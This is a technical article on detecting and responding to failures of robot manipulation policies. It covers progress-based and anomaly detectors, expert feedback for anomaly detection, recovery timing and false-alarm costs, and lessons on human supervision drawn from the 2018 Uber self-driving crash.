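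If successful handovers take 100 steps, about 0.4 of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe reads 0.7, the score is 0.3 and the arm is well behind schedule.

In simulation, with a 5% false alarm rate, the probe caught 19% of failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. Elapsed time is part of the score, so the score rises whenever the robot makes no progress. This is sensible, but it makes it especially important to compare the probe with a detector that uses only elapsed time, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not report that comparison.

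Their real-robot results are less clear than the reported averages suggest. They used *AUROC*, the chance that a failing case scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. They report an average over six tasks of 0.78 for Progress Probes and 0.69 for logpZO, but the individual task scores in the same table average 0.72 for Progress Probes and 0.76 for logpZO. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored only 0.26 after training on that task and 0.84 when the task was left out of training. With about ten failures per task, a difference between methods on a single task is weak evidence that one is better.

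**VLA-TuG** learns from failures as well as successes. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used another AI model to mark when each failure began, at a cost of about one cent per failed run. They trained the detector only on what happened before that moment, so that it would learn the signs of an approaching failure instead of its aftermath.

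Labelled failures also make it possible to bound the miss rate. VLA-TuG searches for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below a chosen limit and catches at least a chosen share of failures before they begin. It returns no threshold if it finds none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials for false alarm limits between 15% and 50%. On familiar tasks, every threshold it returned met both requirements. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal calibration.

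Declining to give a threshold is useful because it warns the team before the robot is used. But false alarm limits of 15% to 50% are very loose. Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate that at least 58% to 71% of alarms would be real, though that figure depends on failures being common. If a detector catches 60% of failures and flags 20% of successes, 75% of its alarms are real when half the runs fail, but only about 3% are real when one run in 100 fails.

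### Do labelled failures help?

*SAFE* (2025), which introduced a widely used detector of the same name, argues that robots with many skills will often meet unseen tasks, and that a detector should not treat every such task as a failure. SAFE therefore trains on both successes and failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. When tested on OpenVLA, four of its five scores of unfamiliarity had a balanced accuracy of 55% or less on unseen tasks.

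Simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a different explanation. The table shows AUROC for whole runs, first for a detector trained on all six tasks and then for a detector tested on tasks left out of its training.

| Detector | Learns from failures | All tasks in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| RND on camera images | No | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Variation in possible actions | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
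| Progress Probes | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, version with memory | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The two scores that measure unfamiliarity did much worse on unseen tasks, but the two other methods that learned without failures did not. What a detector measures therefore seems to matter more than whether it was trained on failures. Every new task is unfamiliar, even when the robot is doing it well, but a robot that falls behind on one may really be failing.

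Failures can still help if the labels are good. SAFE marks every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was working normally. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that this makes alarms come too early or too late. Park and colleagues avoid labelling individual moments. Their training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the point where a failed run's score rises most sharply, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On new kinds of skill, VLA-TuG scored 39 out of 100 for early detection, compared with 30 for the better version of SAFE and 22 for STAC, which uses no failures. On a real robot doing unseen tasks, it scored only slightly higher than SAFE, 25.8 to 25.1. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test Progress Probes, so their results do not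 show that a detector trained with labelled failures beats the best one trained without them.

Collecting more failures will not always help either. The study of sparse internal features cut a simulated data set down to the same numbers of failed and successful runs as in its physical robot data. The detector still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 or more in simulation, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot. The study attributes the gap to how little of each failure the robot's recordings contained. A team should therefore save the whole lead-up to every takeover, and stage complete failures with a blunt tool and a dummy hand.

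On this evidence, a new workshop should start with successful runs and a score that measures progress or consistency, then add labelled failures as they accumulate. It will need some failures anyway, because it cannot measure the miss rate from successful runs alone.

### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking failures

Green screwdriver handles are new to the arm but do not affect the handover. Mahato and Ren saw a similar case when they changed the colours in OpenVLA's camera images. None of 100 runs failed, which is surprising because 43 of 100 failed with normal colours, but the result shows that a visible change need not cause failure. Blacking out part of the image raised the number of failures to 83.

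Failures can also happen in scenes that look normal. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping objects, blocked views and small control errors that build up as examples. In *RAFAIL* (2026), several novelty scores peaked well before or after the robot failed, which suggests they were reacting to something else. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since its features and plans may both look normal. VLA-FAIL would probably also miss the arm that presents a claw hammer for striking when the mechanic wants to pull nails.

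Some systems add a model that can interpret the scene. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses one to dismiss harmless anomalies and reports a 17.38% gain in accuracy on the BotFails test set. The filter could also dismiss a real failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses such a model to raise extra alarms when a robot moves smoothly but gets no closer to finishing. This catches failures that a consistency score misses, but may raise more false alarms.

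To find out how a detector handles both problems, a team needs test runs of four kinds:

| | Handover succeeds | Handover fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | Usual tool and lighting | Hammer presented the wrong way for the job |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | Green handles | Thick glove hides the position of the fingers |

The team should report false alarms separately for the two kinds of success and misses separately for the two kinds of failure. If it pools them, a detector that only recognises unfamiliar scenes can look good when most test failures happen in such scenes. Each comparison should include a clock as a baseline and use runs that are still in progress at the same step. Each group also needs enough runs. If a detector raises no alarms in 20 successful handovers with green handles, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate for them is still about 14%.

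## Improving an anomaly detector with expert labels

When a mechanic dismisses an alarm about a green handle, the team gains a label that could prevent similar false alarms. Such labels help because unusual runs are often harmless. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong et al., 2017) distinguishes outliers, which have a low probability under a model, from anomalies, which come from a different process than the normal cases. An expert has to decide which outliers are anomalies.

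An anomaly detector can rank unusual but legitimate records above the ones experts want to find. In accounting, auditors look for errors and fraud among journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts, but have time to examine only a few. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, ran nine detectors on a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of which were anomalous. For five of the detectors, at least 96 of the 100 highest-ranked entries were legitimate. These legitimate entries involved accounts that the company rarely used, such as those for wages and rent.

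### Active anomaly discovery

An *isolation forest* detects outliers using random decision trees. To build a tree, the software picks a random feature, such as the arm's top speed, and a random threshold between that feature's lowest and highest values. It splits the runs at that threshold, then keeps splitting each group the same way until every run is alone.

Suppose five handovers had top speeds of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 60 cm per second. The first threshold has a 37 in 40 chance of falling between 23 and 60, which would isolate the fast run in one split. The run at 21 needs at least two splits. A run's score is the negative of its average number of splits over all the trees, so unusual runs score highest.

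*Active anomaly discovery* (AAD) adds an expert. Each split creates regions, and each region has a weight that starts at −1. A run's score in one tree is the sum of the weights of the regions it falls in. Das and colleagues used 100 trees and repeated four steps:

1. The expert sees the highest-scoring run that nobody has labelled.
2. The expert labels it as an anomaly or as normal.
3. Software adjusts the weights so that labelled anomalies score above a cutoff and labelled normal runs score below it. The cutoff is the score that separates the top 3% of runs from the rest. A penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.
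4. Software ranks the runs again.

The trees never change. Here is one update for a single tree, leaving out the penalty and the region that contains every run. The cutoff is −3.

| Run | Regions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on a wrench | A, B | −2 | −3.5 |
| Glare on a screwdriver | A, C, D | −3 | −3.75 |
| Tool slips in strong glare | A, C, E | −3 | −3.75 |
| Knife offered blade first | F, G, H | −3 | −3 |

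The wrench run scores highest, and the expert labels it normal. Its score is 1 point above the cutoff, so its error is 1. The weights of A and B contribute equally to that error, so the software lowers each by the same step, here 0.75, to −1.75. If the expert had labelled a run below the cutoff as an anomaly, the software would have raised the weights of its regions instead. Das and colleagues count the average error on anomalies 100 times as heavily as the average error on normal runs.

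The expert sees the knife next. The glare on the screwdriver has dropped down the list without anyone reviewing it, which saves time. But the slipping tool has dropped too, because it shares region A with the harmless glare. A full forest limits this damage because the two runs will fall in different regions in many of the other trees.

In tests on eight data sets, Das and colleagues found that AAD often revealed more anomalies than the original forest for the same number of cases reviewed. AAD has a setting that controls how strongly labelled anomalies must outrank other cases, and the researchers warn that a very large value keeps the search in regions where experts have already found anomalies.

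### What experts never see

AAD shows the expert only the cases it ranks highest. Suppose reviewers examine every run that a detector flags and find 160 real anomalies. They now know how many alarms were false, but not how many anomalies are among the 1,000 runs it did not flag, because their labels would be the same whether it had missed none or 500.

The remedy is to check some of the unflagged runs at random, as a team would to interpret a falling intervention rate. If reviewers check 5% of the 1,000 runs and find 2 anomalies among those 50, each one stands for 20 runs. The detector therefore missed about 40, and its miss rate is about

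40 / (160 + 40) = 20%.

This estimate is very uncertain. With 2 anomalies in 50 runs, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 3% to 46%. Finding 8 anomalies in 200 runs would give the same estimate but narrow the interval to about 10% to 33%.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use random checks to keep adjusting a detector's threshold. They call the miss rate the "false positive rate", because a positive in their paper is a normal case. Their procedure works as follows:

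1. At first, an expert reviews every case.
2. Software uses the labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold, and adds a margin for uncertainty.
3. It chooses the threshold that flags the fewest cases while keeping the estimate plus the margin below a limit, such as 5%.
4. From then on, the expert reviews every flagged case and a random share of the others, which was 20% in the tests. Each anomaly from the random share counts five times. The software updates the threshold as labels arrive.

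The margin has to hold for every threshold at all times, because the software repeatedly checks the data and resets the threshold. An ordinary 95% interval would eventually be wrong by chance. Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that their margin keeps the miss rate below the limit with a chosen probability, as long as conditions stay the same. Their tests used a narrower margin, with constants tuned by simulation, and the miss rate still remained at or below 5%.

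Conformal calibration on normal cases bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed anomalies. On a standard set of image tests, thresholds that let through 95% of normal images also let through 60% to 96% of out-of-distribution images.

The procedure takes a lot of expert time when anomalies are rare. In simulations where 20% of cases were anomalies, the expert had to review about 1,770 cases before the software found a safe threshold. With 2.5% anomalies, it took 14,167. Both sets contained about 354 anomalies. If one handover in 1,000 fails, collecting that many failures would take 354,000 handovers, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 11,800 hours. The procedure suits work in which unfamiliar cases are common and an expert is already available, such as reading brain scans.

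The guarantee still holds if anomalies become more or less common, because the miss rate is calculated only from anomalies. It fails if anomalies become harder to recognise. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tried using only recent anomalies for the estimate. A shorter window responds faster to a change but needs a wider margin, so it sends more normal cases to the expert.

Adjusting the threshold cannot improve a poor score. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labelled anomalies to retrain the score, at first after every 100 new ones. It then finds a safe threshold for the new score and switches to that score only if it clearly lets more normal cases pass. In image tests with one starting score, the share of normal images that passed was over 40% higher than with threshold adjustment alone.

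Retraining also made ASAT more vulnerable to change. When Yamada and colleagues switched to a new kind of anomaly, ASAT's miss rate rose further above the limit than the simpler method's, because retraining had tuned its score to the old kind. ASAT recovered quickly, but a dangerous new failure might occur before it does. Their proof covers a stricter version of ASAT than the one they tested, in which the software estimates the miss rate only from cases that arrived after the latest retraining.

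### More anomalies, few new types

Gronewald and colleagues tested whether labels help auditors find more types of anomaly or only more anomalies. Their ledger contained eight types, including unusually high amounts, weekend entries and payments through a hidden "shadow" bank account.

The detector was DeepSAD, a neural network that converts each entry into a point. Training pulls unlabelled entries and those an auditor has labelled normal towards a centre, and pushes labelled anomalies away from it. An entry's anomaly score is its distance from the centre. A simulated auditor, who always gave the right answer, reviewed 25 entries in each of four rounds. The first 25 came from the ranking of an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and reconstructs each entry, then scores it by how much the reconstruction differs from the original. DeepSAD was retrained before each later round.

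The researchers repeated the procedure without giving DeepSAD the labels, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of retraining. The table shows averages over three runs, with the range across runs in the last column.

| Method | Anomalies in 100 reviews | Types found, out of 8 | Share of anomalies from the most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 40.0 | 2.7 | 70–95% |
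| Retraining without labels | 40.3 | 3.3 | 57–80% |
| Retraining with labels | 68.3 | 3.0 | 79–91% |

The labels helped find 28 more anomalies for the same effort. They also made the results more consistent, with 64 to 71 anomalies found in each run, compared with 19 to 64 for the original ranking. But most of the gain came from one type of anomaly per run. In one run, the number of shadow-account entries found rose from 15 to 55, while the number of high amounts fell from 46 to 9. The auditor never saw four of the types, which together made up 450 of the 850 anomalies.

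The original ranking was already narrow, so feedback did not cause the problem. Feedback helped find many more anomalies but did not make the results less narrow. This evidence comes from one synthetic ledger and an auditor who never made mistakes. The researchers also tried the procedure on four real companies' ledgers with planted anomalies, where it found 17 to 49 more anomalies per 100 reviews than the original ranking. They did not record the types of anomalies it found, so it is unknown whether those results were also narrow.

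On the largest of these ledgers, three detectors without any feedback each found 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries, compared with DeepSAD's 76. However, at least 95 of the 98 were of one type. To expose lists this uneven, Gronewald and colleagues propose a score that limits the credit for each type to a fair share of the review budget. With 100 reviews and five common types, the limit is 20 each, so a list with 98 anomalies of one type earns about a fifth of the full score.

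### Why feedback deepens what is already known

Experts label entries from the top of the ranking, so the network learns about the anomaly types it already ranks highly. Similar entries then rise in the ranking and fill the next round of reviews. DeepSAD also pulls every unlabelled entry towards the centre, including hundreds of anomalies that nobody has reviewed. This may make the undiscovered types look more normal than before.

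More labels would not have helped with every type of anomaly. In a "cross-linked clearing", an entry that should settle one transaction refers to an unrelated one. The detectors assessed each entry separately, so they could not detect the mismatch. Even a model trained on the true labels ranked none of these 20 entries in its first 1,000. When the researchers counted the differences between each such entry and the one it referred to, all 20 appeared in the first 1,000. Similarly, the arm's detector cannot learn from labels that a hammer is the wrong way round if the recordings do not include the job the mechanic is doing.

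### Widening the search

Gronewald and colleagues suggest searching for types that are missing from the reviewed entries, though they did not test this. A team could reserve some of its reviews for the cases that differ most from those its experts have labelled. Many of these would be harmless oddities, so the team would find fewer anomalies per hour.

Random checks are better for measuring the miss rate than for finding rare types of anomaly. An auditor would need more than 14,000 random reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 cross-linked clearings.

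Using several detectors may be more efficient. Two simple detectors, which score how rare the value in each field is, found all eight types of anomaly within their first 1,386 and 1,103 entries respectively. The detector that found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 entries needed 4,641 entries to find all eight types. An auditor could take entries from each detector's list in turn, but Gronewald and colleagues did not test combinations of detectors either.

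*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) compared three ways of choosing which astronomical objects an expert labels, giving each method 100 labels. PineForest is an isolation forest that replaces its least useful trees after each label. Astronomaly predicts how interesting an expert would find each object, and adjusts the prediction according to how close the object is to labelled ones. Protege also predicts interest, but shows the expert some objects whose predictions are uncertain. The methods were used to search first for stars that vary in brightness, and then for merging or distorted galaxies.

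| Method | Variable stars in 100 objects | Unusual galaxies in 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

The best method for stars was the worst for galaxies, so a team should try several on its own data. Even after the 100 labels on stars, 97 of Astronomaly's next 100 recommendations were faults in the data, the kind of outlier that the expert kept rejecting.

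Sreejith and Nichol then combined Protege and PineForest to search 10,000 galaxy images. They found 799 unusual objects, including 202 ring galaxies and 29 known or possible gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it. A combined search can therefore find several kinds of anomaly, although sorting these objects took far more effort than labeling 100 images.

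### Threshold, retraining or stored examples

The simplest way to use an expert's labels is to move the detector's threshold, but this doesn't change how the detector ranks cases. If a harmless green handle scores 8 and a knife offered blade first scores 7, any threshold that flags the knife will also flag the handle. Retraining or reweighting the detector can reverse their order, but it may also change the scores of cases that nobody has checked.

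Some detectors keep a store of normal examples that a team can edit directly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) applies this approach to PatchCore, which inspects photographs of products for defects. PatchCore divides each photograph into 784 patches and compares them with stored patches from normal products. The patch furthest from its nearest stored neighbours determines the photograph's anomaly score.

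If an inspector says a flagged product is normal, the method adds patches from its photograph to the store. Similar products immediately score lower, without retraining. If the inspector finds a defect the method missed, the method deletes the five stored patches nearest to the most unusual part of the photograph, so similar defects should score higher.

Abbas and colleagues tested this on 15 categories of product and material. They measured the results on photographs not used for the corrections, because otherwise the detector would have compared some photographs with copies of themselves. When the detector started with only ten normal examples, the corrections significantly improved 12 categories and harmed none. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set of 60 to 391 photographs.

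When the detector started with a full training set, adding every patch made results significantly worse in four categories. Adding only patches that were further from the store than the median normal patch made results significantly worse in just one, photographs of grids. The restriction is worth using because most patches of a falsely flagged product look like ones already in the store.

The simulated inspector was always right and was also shown defects that the detector had missed. A real inspector would not know which unflagged products to check. Including the missed defects probably did not inflate the results much, because deleting patches near them had almost no effect. Nearly all of the gain came from correcting false alarms, which a real inspector does see.

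| Use of the label | What changes | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | How many cases the detector flags | Works with any score and can limit the miss rate | Cannot separate cases that the score ranks in the wrong order |
| Reweight or retrain | The ranking of many cases | Can learn a new distinction | May specialise in known types |
| Edit stored examples | Scores of cases similar to the new example | Takes effect at once, and engineers can inspect the change | One wrong label can hide a whole kind of failure |

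If a tired reviewer marks a blade-first handover as normal and it is added to the store, the detector may not flag later blade-first handovers, so no reviewer will see them and correct the mistake. A team should record who approved each stored example, so that it can delete bad ones, and keep a set of known failures to test the detector after every edit. For the arm, editing the store is a good way to deal with green handles. Retraining makes more sense once the team has labelled examples of several kinds of failure.

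### When experts disagree

Experts in astronomy often disagree on what counts as an anomaly, although all of these methods assume that experts can agree. Fink, a service that filters alerts about changes in the night sky, sends experts the ten most unusual alerts each night. In *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026), 31 volunteers marked alerts with a thumbs up for an anomaly or a thumbs down for a normal object. They gave 789 reactions to observations in one colour of light and 744 to observations in another.

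Most classes of object included some labeled as anomalies and others labeled as normal. Dwarf novae, double stars that brighten in sudden outbursts, were the largest class in both groups. A specialist in dwarf novae may want to see every one, while someone searching for new kinds of explosion would rather not see them.

When the volunteers agreed, their feedback had the effect they intended. They consistently marked eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, as normal. After Pruzhinskaya and colleagues retrained the forest using AAD, most of these stars dropped out of the top ranks. For the classes that people disagree about, the team plans to build a separate model for each expert's interests.

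Separate models make sense when people want different things from the same data, but not when two mechanics disagree about whether a blade passed too close to a hand. Both mechanics need protection from the same arm, so the team should agree on a written rule, such as a minimum distance, and label the run again. Until then, the team can keep both labels and treat the run as a possible failure. Das and colleagues' weighting has a similar effect, because a single "anomaly" label will usually outweigh a "normal" one for the same run.

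Labeling mistakes matter most in random checks, where each label stands for many cases. In the example with 160 known anomalies, if one of the two anomalies from the random check were really a normal run, the estimated number of misses would fall from 40 to 20, and the miss rate from 20% to 11%. A second expert should therefore look at every anomaly a random check finds and some of the runs the first expert labeled normal. ASAT's guarantee assumes correct labels, and Yamada and colleagues leave the effect of mistakes to future work.

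### When nobody confirms an alarm

Many alarms never receive a label. Suppose a fleet of connected vehicles sends alarms about strange sensor readings or possible hacking to a control room, and the software treats any alarm as false if nobody confirms it within a day. This keeps the queue short, and if most alarms are false, most of these automatic labels will be right.

Even when few of the automatic labels are wrong, they can mislabel most of the real anomalies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alarms are real, and staff have time to check only 200, chosen at random. They confirm 10 real alarms, and the software labels the other 800 as false, including 40 real ones. Only 5% of the automatic labels are wrong, but 80% of the real anomalies are now labeled false.

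If engineers retrain the detector on these labels, four out of every five anomalies it learns from will be wrongly labelled. It may then stop raising alarms about that kind of event, and the drop in alarms will look like an improvement. The recorded share of real alarms will also be 1% instead of 5%, which could persuade managers to give staff even less time for checking.

An alarm may also go unconfirmed because of the problem that triggered it, for example if an attacker has cut the vehicle's connection or the driver is injured. The default label would then be most likely to be wrong in the most serious cases.

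A control room can close old alarms without labelling them as false. The software should record each alarm as "confirmed", "rejected" or "not reviewed", and train only on the first two. If staff review 200 of 1,000 alarms at random and confirm 10, they can estimate that about 50 of the 1,000 were real. If they check the most serious-looking alarms first, which is better for preventing harm, they should also check a random sample of the rest and weight those results to represent all the remaining alarms.

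## Checking that an alarm or a human supervisor can prevent harm in time

Expert labels can show whether an alarm was correct, but a correct alarm does not prevent harm if it comes too late or triggers the wrong response. A team therefore has to test the detector together with the response, such as an automatic stop, a recovery movement or a takeover.

### When a failing run can still be saved

In a simulator, researchers can go back to a moment before a robot failed and test whether stopping it then would have helped, which they can't do with a real robot. In RESCUE, published in October 2026, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two vision-language-action models on simulated tasks and saved the complete state of the robot, its surroundings and its policy every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted the simulation from these saved states and tried different responses. The study covered 1,562 original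 runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 restarts.

They compared two responses. In the simpler one, the policy continued with small random changes to the arm's movements. In the other, the arm first followed a fixed recovery script, in which it froze, put down anything it seemed to be holding, backed away and settled before the policy resumed. Each restart had only the time left in the original run, which ended at 220 steps.

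A moment is *recoverable* if an available response would succeed at least half the time. The researchers tried each response four times from a saved moment, and 16 times where the result was close. They used a cautious estimate of the success rate, so two successes in four were not enough. A run's *recoverability horizon* is its last recoverable moment.

| Policy | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
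|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered conditions | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered conditions | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate movement noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong movement noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With either response allowed, 34 of the 66 failures in the top row were recoverable at some point. The other 32 were never recoverable, so no alarm could have prevented those failures without a better response.

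All of these runs had originally failed while the policy continued, so "recoverable by continuing" means that slightly different movements would probably have succeeded. When the researchers removed the random changes, continuing rescued none of the 61 top-row failures they could replay exactly, but the script still made 31 of them recoverable. For this policy, the script was therefore a real improvement over continuing.

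The scripted recovery movement did not help π0.5 overall, and it made fewer failures recoverable when noise was added to OpenVLA-OFT's movements. A likely reason is that the script takes 20 to 30 steps and can make the robot release an object it was holding properly. A team should test its recovery movement before connecting it to an alarm, because the movement can cause a run to fail that would have succeeded.

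The horizon often came early, at a median of step 44 among the 14 top-row failures that were recoverable by continuing. Where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm triggered by the drop would have come too late. In the 13 failures that were recoverable either way, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps, which would give a detector much more time.

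All the detectors in the study usually raised their alarms after the horizon for continuing. But for OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so tests of a detector's timing should compare it with random alarms on the same runs.

### How many false alarms a response can afford

The simplest response is to stop the robot, put everything back and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all costs in units of one such reset, which makes it possible to calculate when resetting is worthwhile.

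Suppose 10% of the tool-passing arm's handovers fail. A failed run takes 0.5 times as long as a reset, and a successful one takes 0.4 times as long. The detector catches every failure immediately, and its false alarms come when a run has lasted 0.2 times as long as a reset.

Let C be the average cost of completing a handover from a fresh start without any alarms. One attempt costs 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41 on average. One attempt in ten also leads to a reset and a fresh start, which cost 1 + C. So

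C = 0.41 + 0.1(1 + C),

which gives C = 0.567. The effect of an alarm depends on how the run would have ended:

| Without an alarm, the run would | Cost without an alarm | Cost with an alarm | Effect of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.5 + 1 + C | 0 + 1 + C | Saves 0.5 |
| Succeed | 0.4 | 0.2 + 1 + C | Adds 0.8 + C, or 1.367 |

In 100 runs, catching the ten failures saves 5 resets. If the false alarm rate is f, the 90 good runs produce 90f false alarms, which add 1.367 resets each. The two balance when

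90f × 1.367 = 5,

so the break-even false alarm rate is about 4.1%. Above that, the workshop would do better to ignore the detector and let failing runs finish.

The limit is this low because a failed run needs a reset with or without an alarm. A correct alarm saves only the rest of the run's time, while a false alarm adds an unnecessary reset and a new attempt.

In general, let p be the share of runs that fail and m the detector's miss rate. Let F be the cost of a failed run, S the cost of a successful run, a the cost already incurred when the detector catches a failure, and b the cost already incurred at a false alarm. The break-even rate is

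p(1 − m)(F − a) / [(1 − p)(1 + b − S + C)].

If the detector misses 20% of failures and catches the rest halfway through, the saving in the example falls from 5 resets to 2, and the limit falls to 1.6%.

The same calculation gives the break-even false alarm rate of 2.0% to 3.3% for an ideal detector in RESCUE's main tests. Real detectors had lower break-even rates. One simple detector counted the steps since the gripper had last moved more than a centimetre. With OpenVLA-OFT it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so its break-even rate was 1.0%. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, but the rate on new runs was 7.3%. Acting on its alarms took 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

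The usual measures of accuracy and timing would not have revealed this. The real detectors scored better on those measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms did not clearly cost less than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of detector and response raised no alarms on the test runs. Alarms can still reduce cost when failures are common. With a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time, one detector saved about 0.04 resets per task.

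Every failure in the study was a run that harmlessly ran out of time. Suppose instead that each undetected failure of the arm also does damage worth 10 resets, and that the alarm prevents it. A failed run now costs 10.5, and C rises to 1.678. Catching ten failures saves 105 resets, while each false alarm adds 0.8 + 1.678 = 2.478. The break-even rate is

105 / (90 × 2.478) ≈ 47%.

This holds only if the alarm comes before the damage. An alarm that comes afterwards saves at most 0.5 resets of running time per failure, and the limit falls to about 2%. For a dangerous task, checking that alarms come in time may therefore matter more than modestly reducing the false alarm rate.

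A limit of 47% is also not a sensible target, because it would mean about 42 false alarms for every 10 real ones. The calculation assumes that every alarm gets a response. That would be true of an automatic stop, but a person might start ignoring the alarms.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last seconds before it from the car's data and a camera facing the operator (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

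| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay on braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
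| 0.02 | Still moving at about 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not use it to reduce the impact. Uber therefore relied on the operator in the emergencies that its software handled worst. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

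The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to guard against their inattention.

Uber had removed other protections before the crash. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It also switched off the emergency braking installed by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors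 rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay on braking, kept Volvo's system on and put a second person back in each car. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking without the delay, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

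### Why supervisors stop paying attention

The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, but the problem was wider than one person's misconduct. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule in the preceding year, and even people who follow the rules find it hard to watch a machine that rarely goes wrong.

*Vigilance decline* is the loss of attention during a long watch for rare events. *Over-trust* means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and therefore checking it less. The NTSB treats the combination as "automation complacency" and cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rarer, so a supervisor may get worse at catching them as the policy improves. The Uber operator had completed the same route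 73 times with the software driving.

This is a serious problem for any plan in which a person watches a robot throughout training. Early on, the arm makes frequent mistakes that keep the supervisor busy. By the time dangerous runs have fallen to one in 1,000, the supervisor has seen hundreds of good handovers in a row and has little reason to expect the next one to fail.

Supervisors who stop paying attention lose *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The arm's supervisor has to see that it is holding a knife, understand that the blade is turning towards the mechanic and anticipate that it will reach the mechanic's wrist in two seconds. An alarm can draw the supervisor's eyes back to the arm at once, but the supervisor needs longer to understand what the arm is doing.

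### How long a takeover takes

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports an experiment with 97 drivers in simulators at two universities. The car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes while the participants read, played a phone game, watched a film, did a puzzle, ate, drank or did nothing. They did not have to watch the road. A beep and an on-screen message then prompted them to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe to do so.

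Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 to 3.6 seconds when people had no other activity, and from 4.6 to 5.3 seconds after the game on a handheld phone. Individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. Some people exceeded the 10 seconds that regulations allow for this kind of system, though nobody had told them about the limit. In one scenario the car was travelling at 68 mph, which would take it about 150 metres in five seconds.

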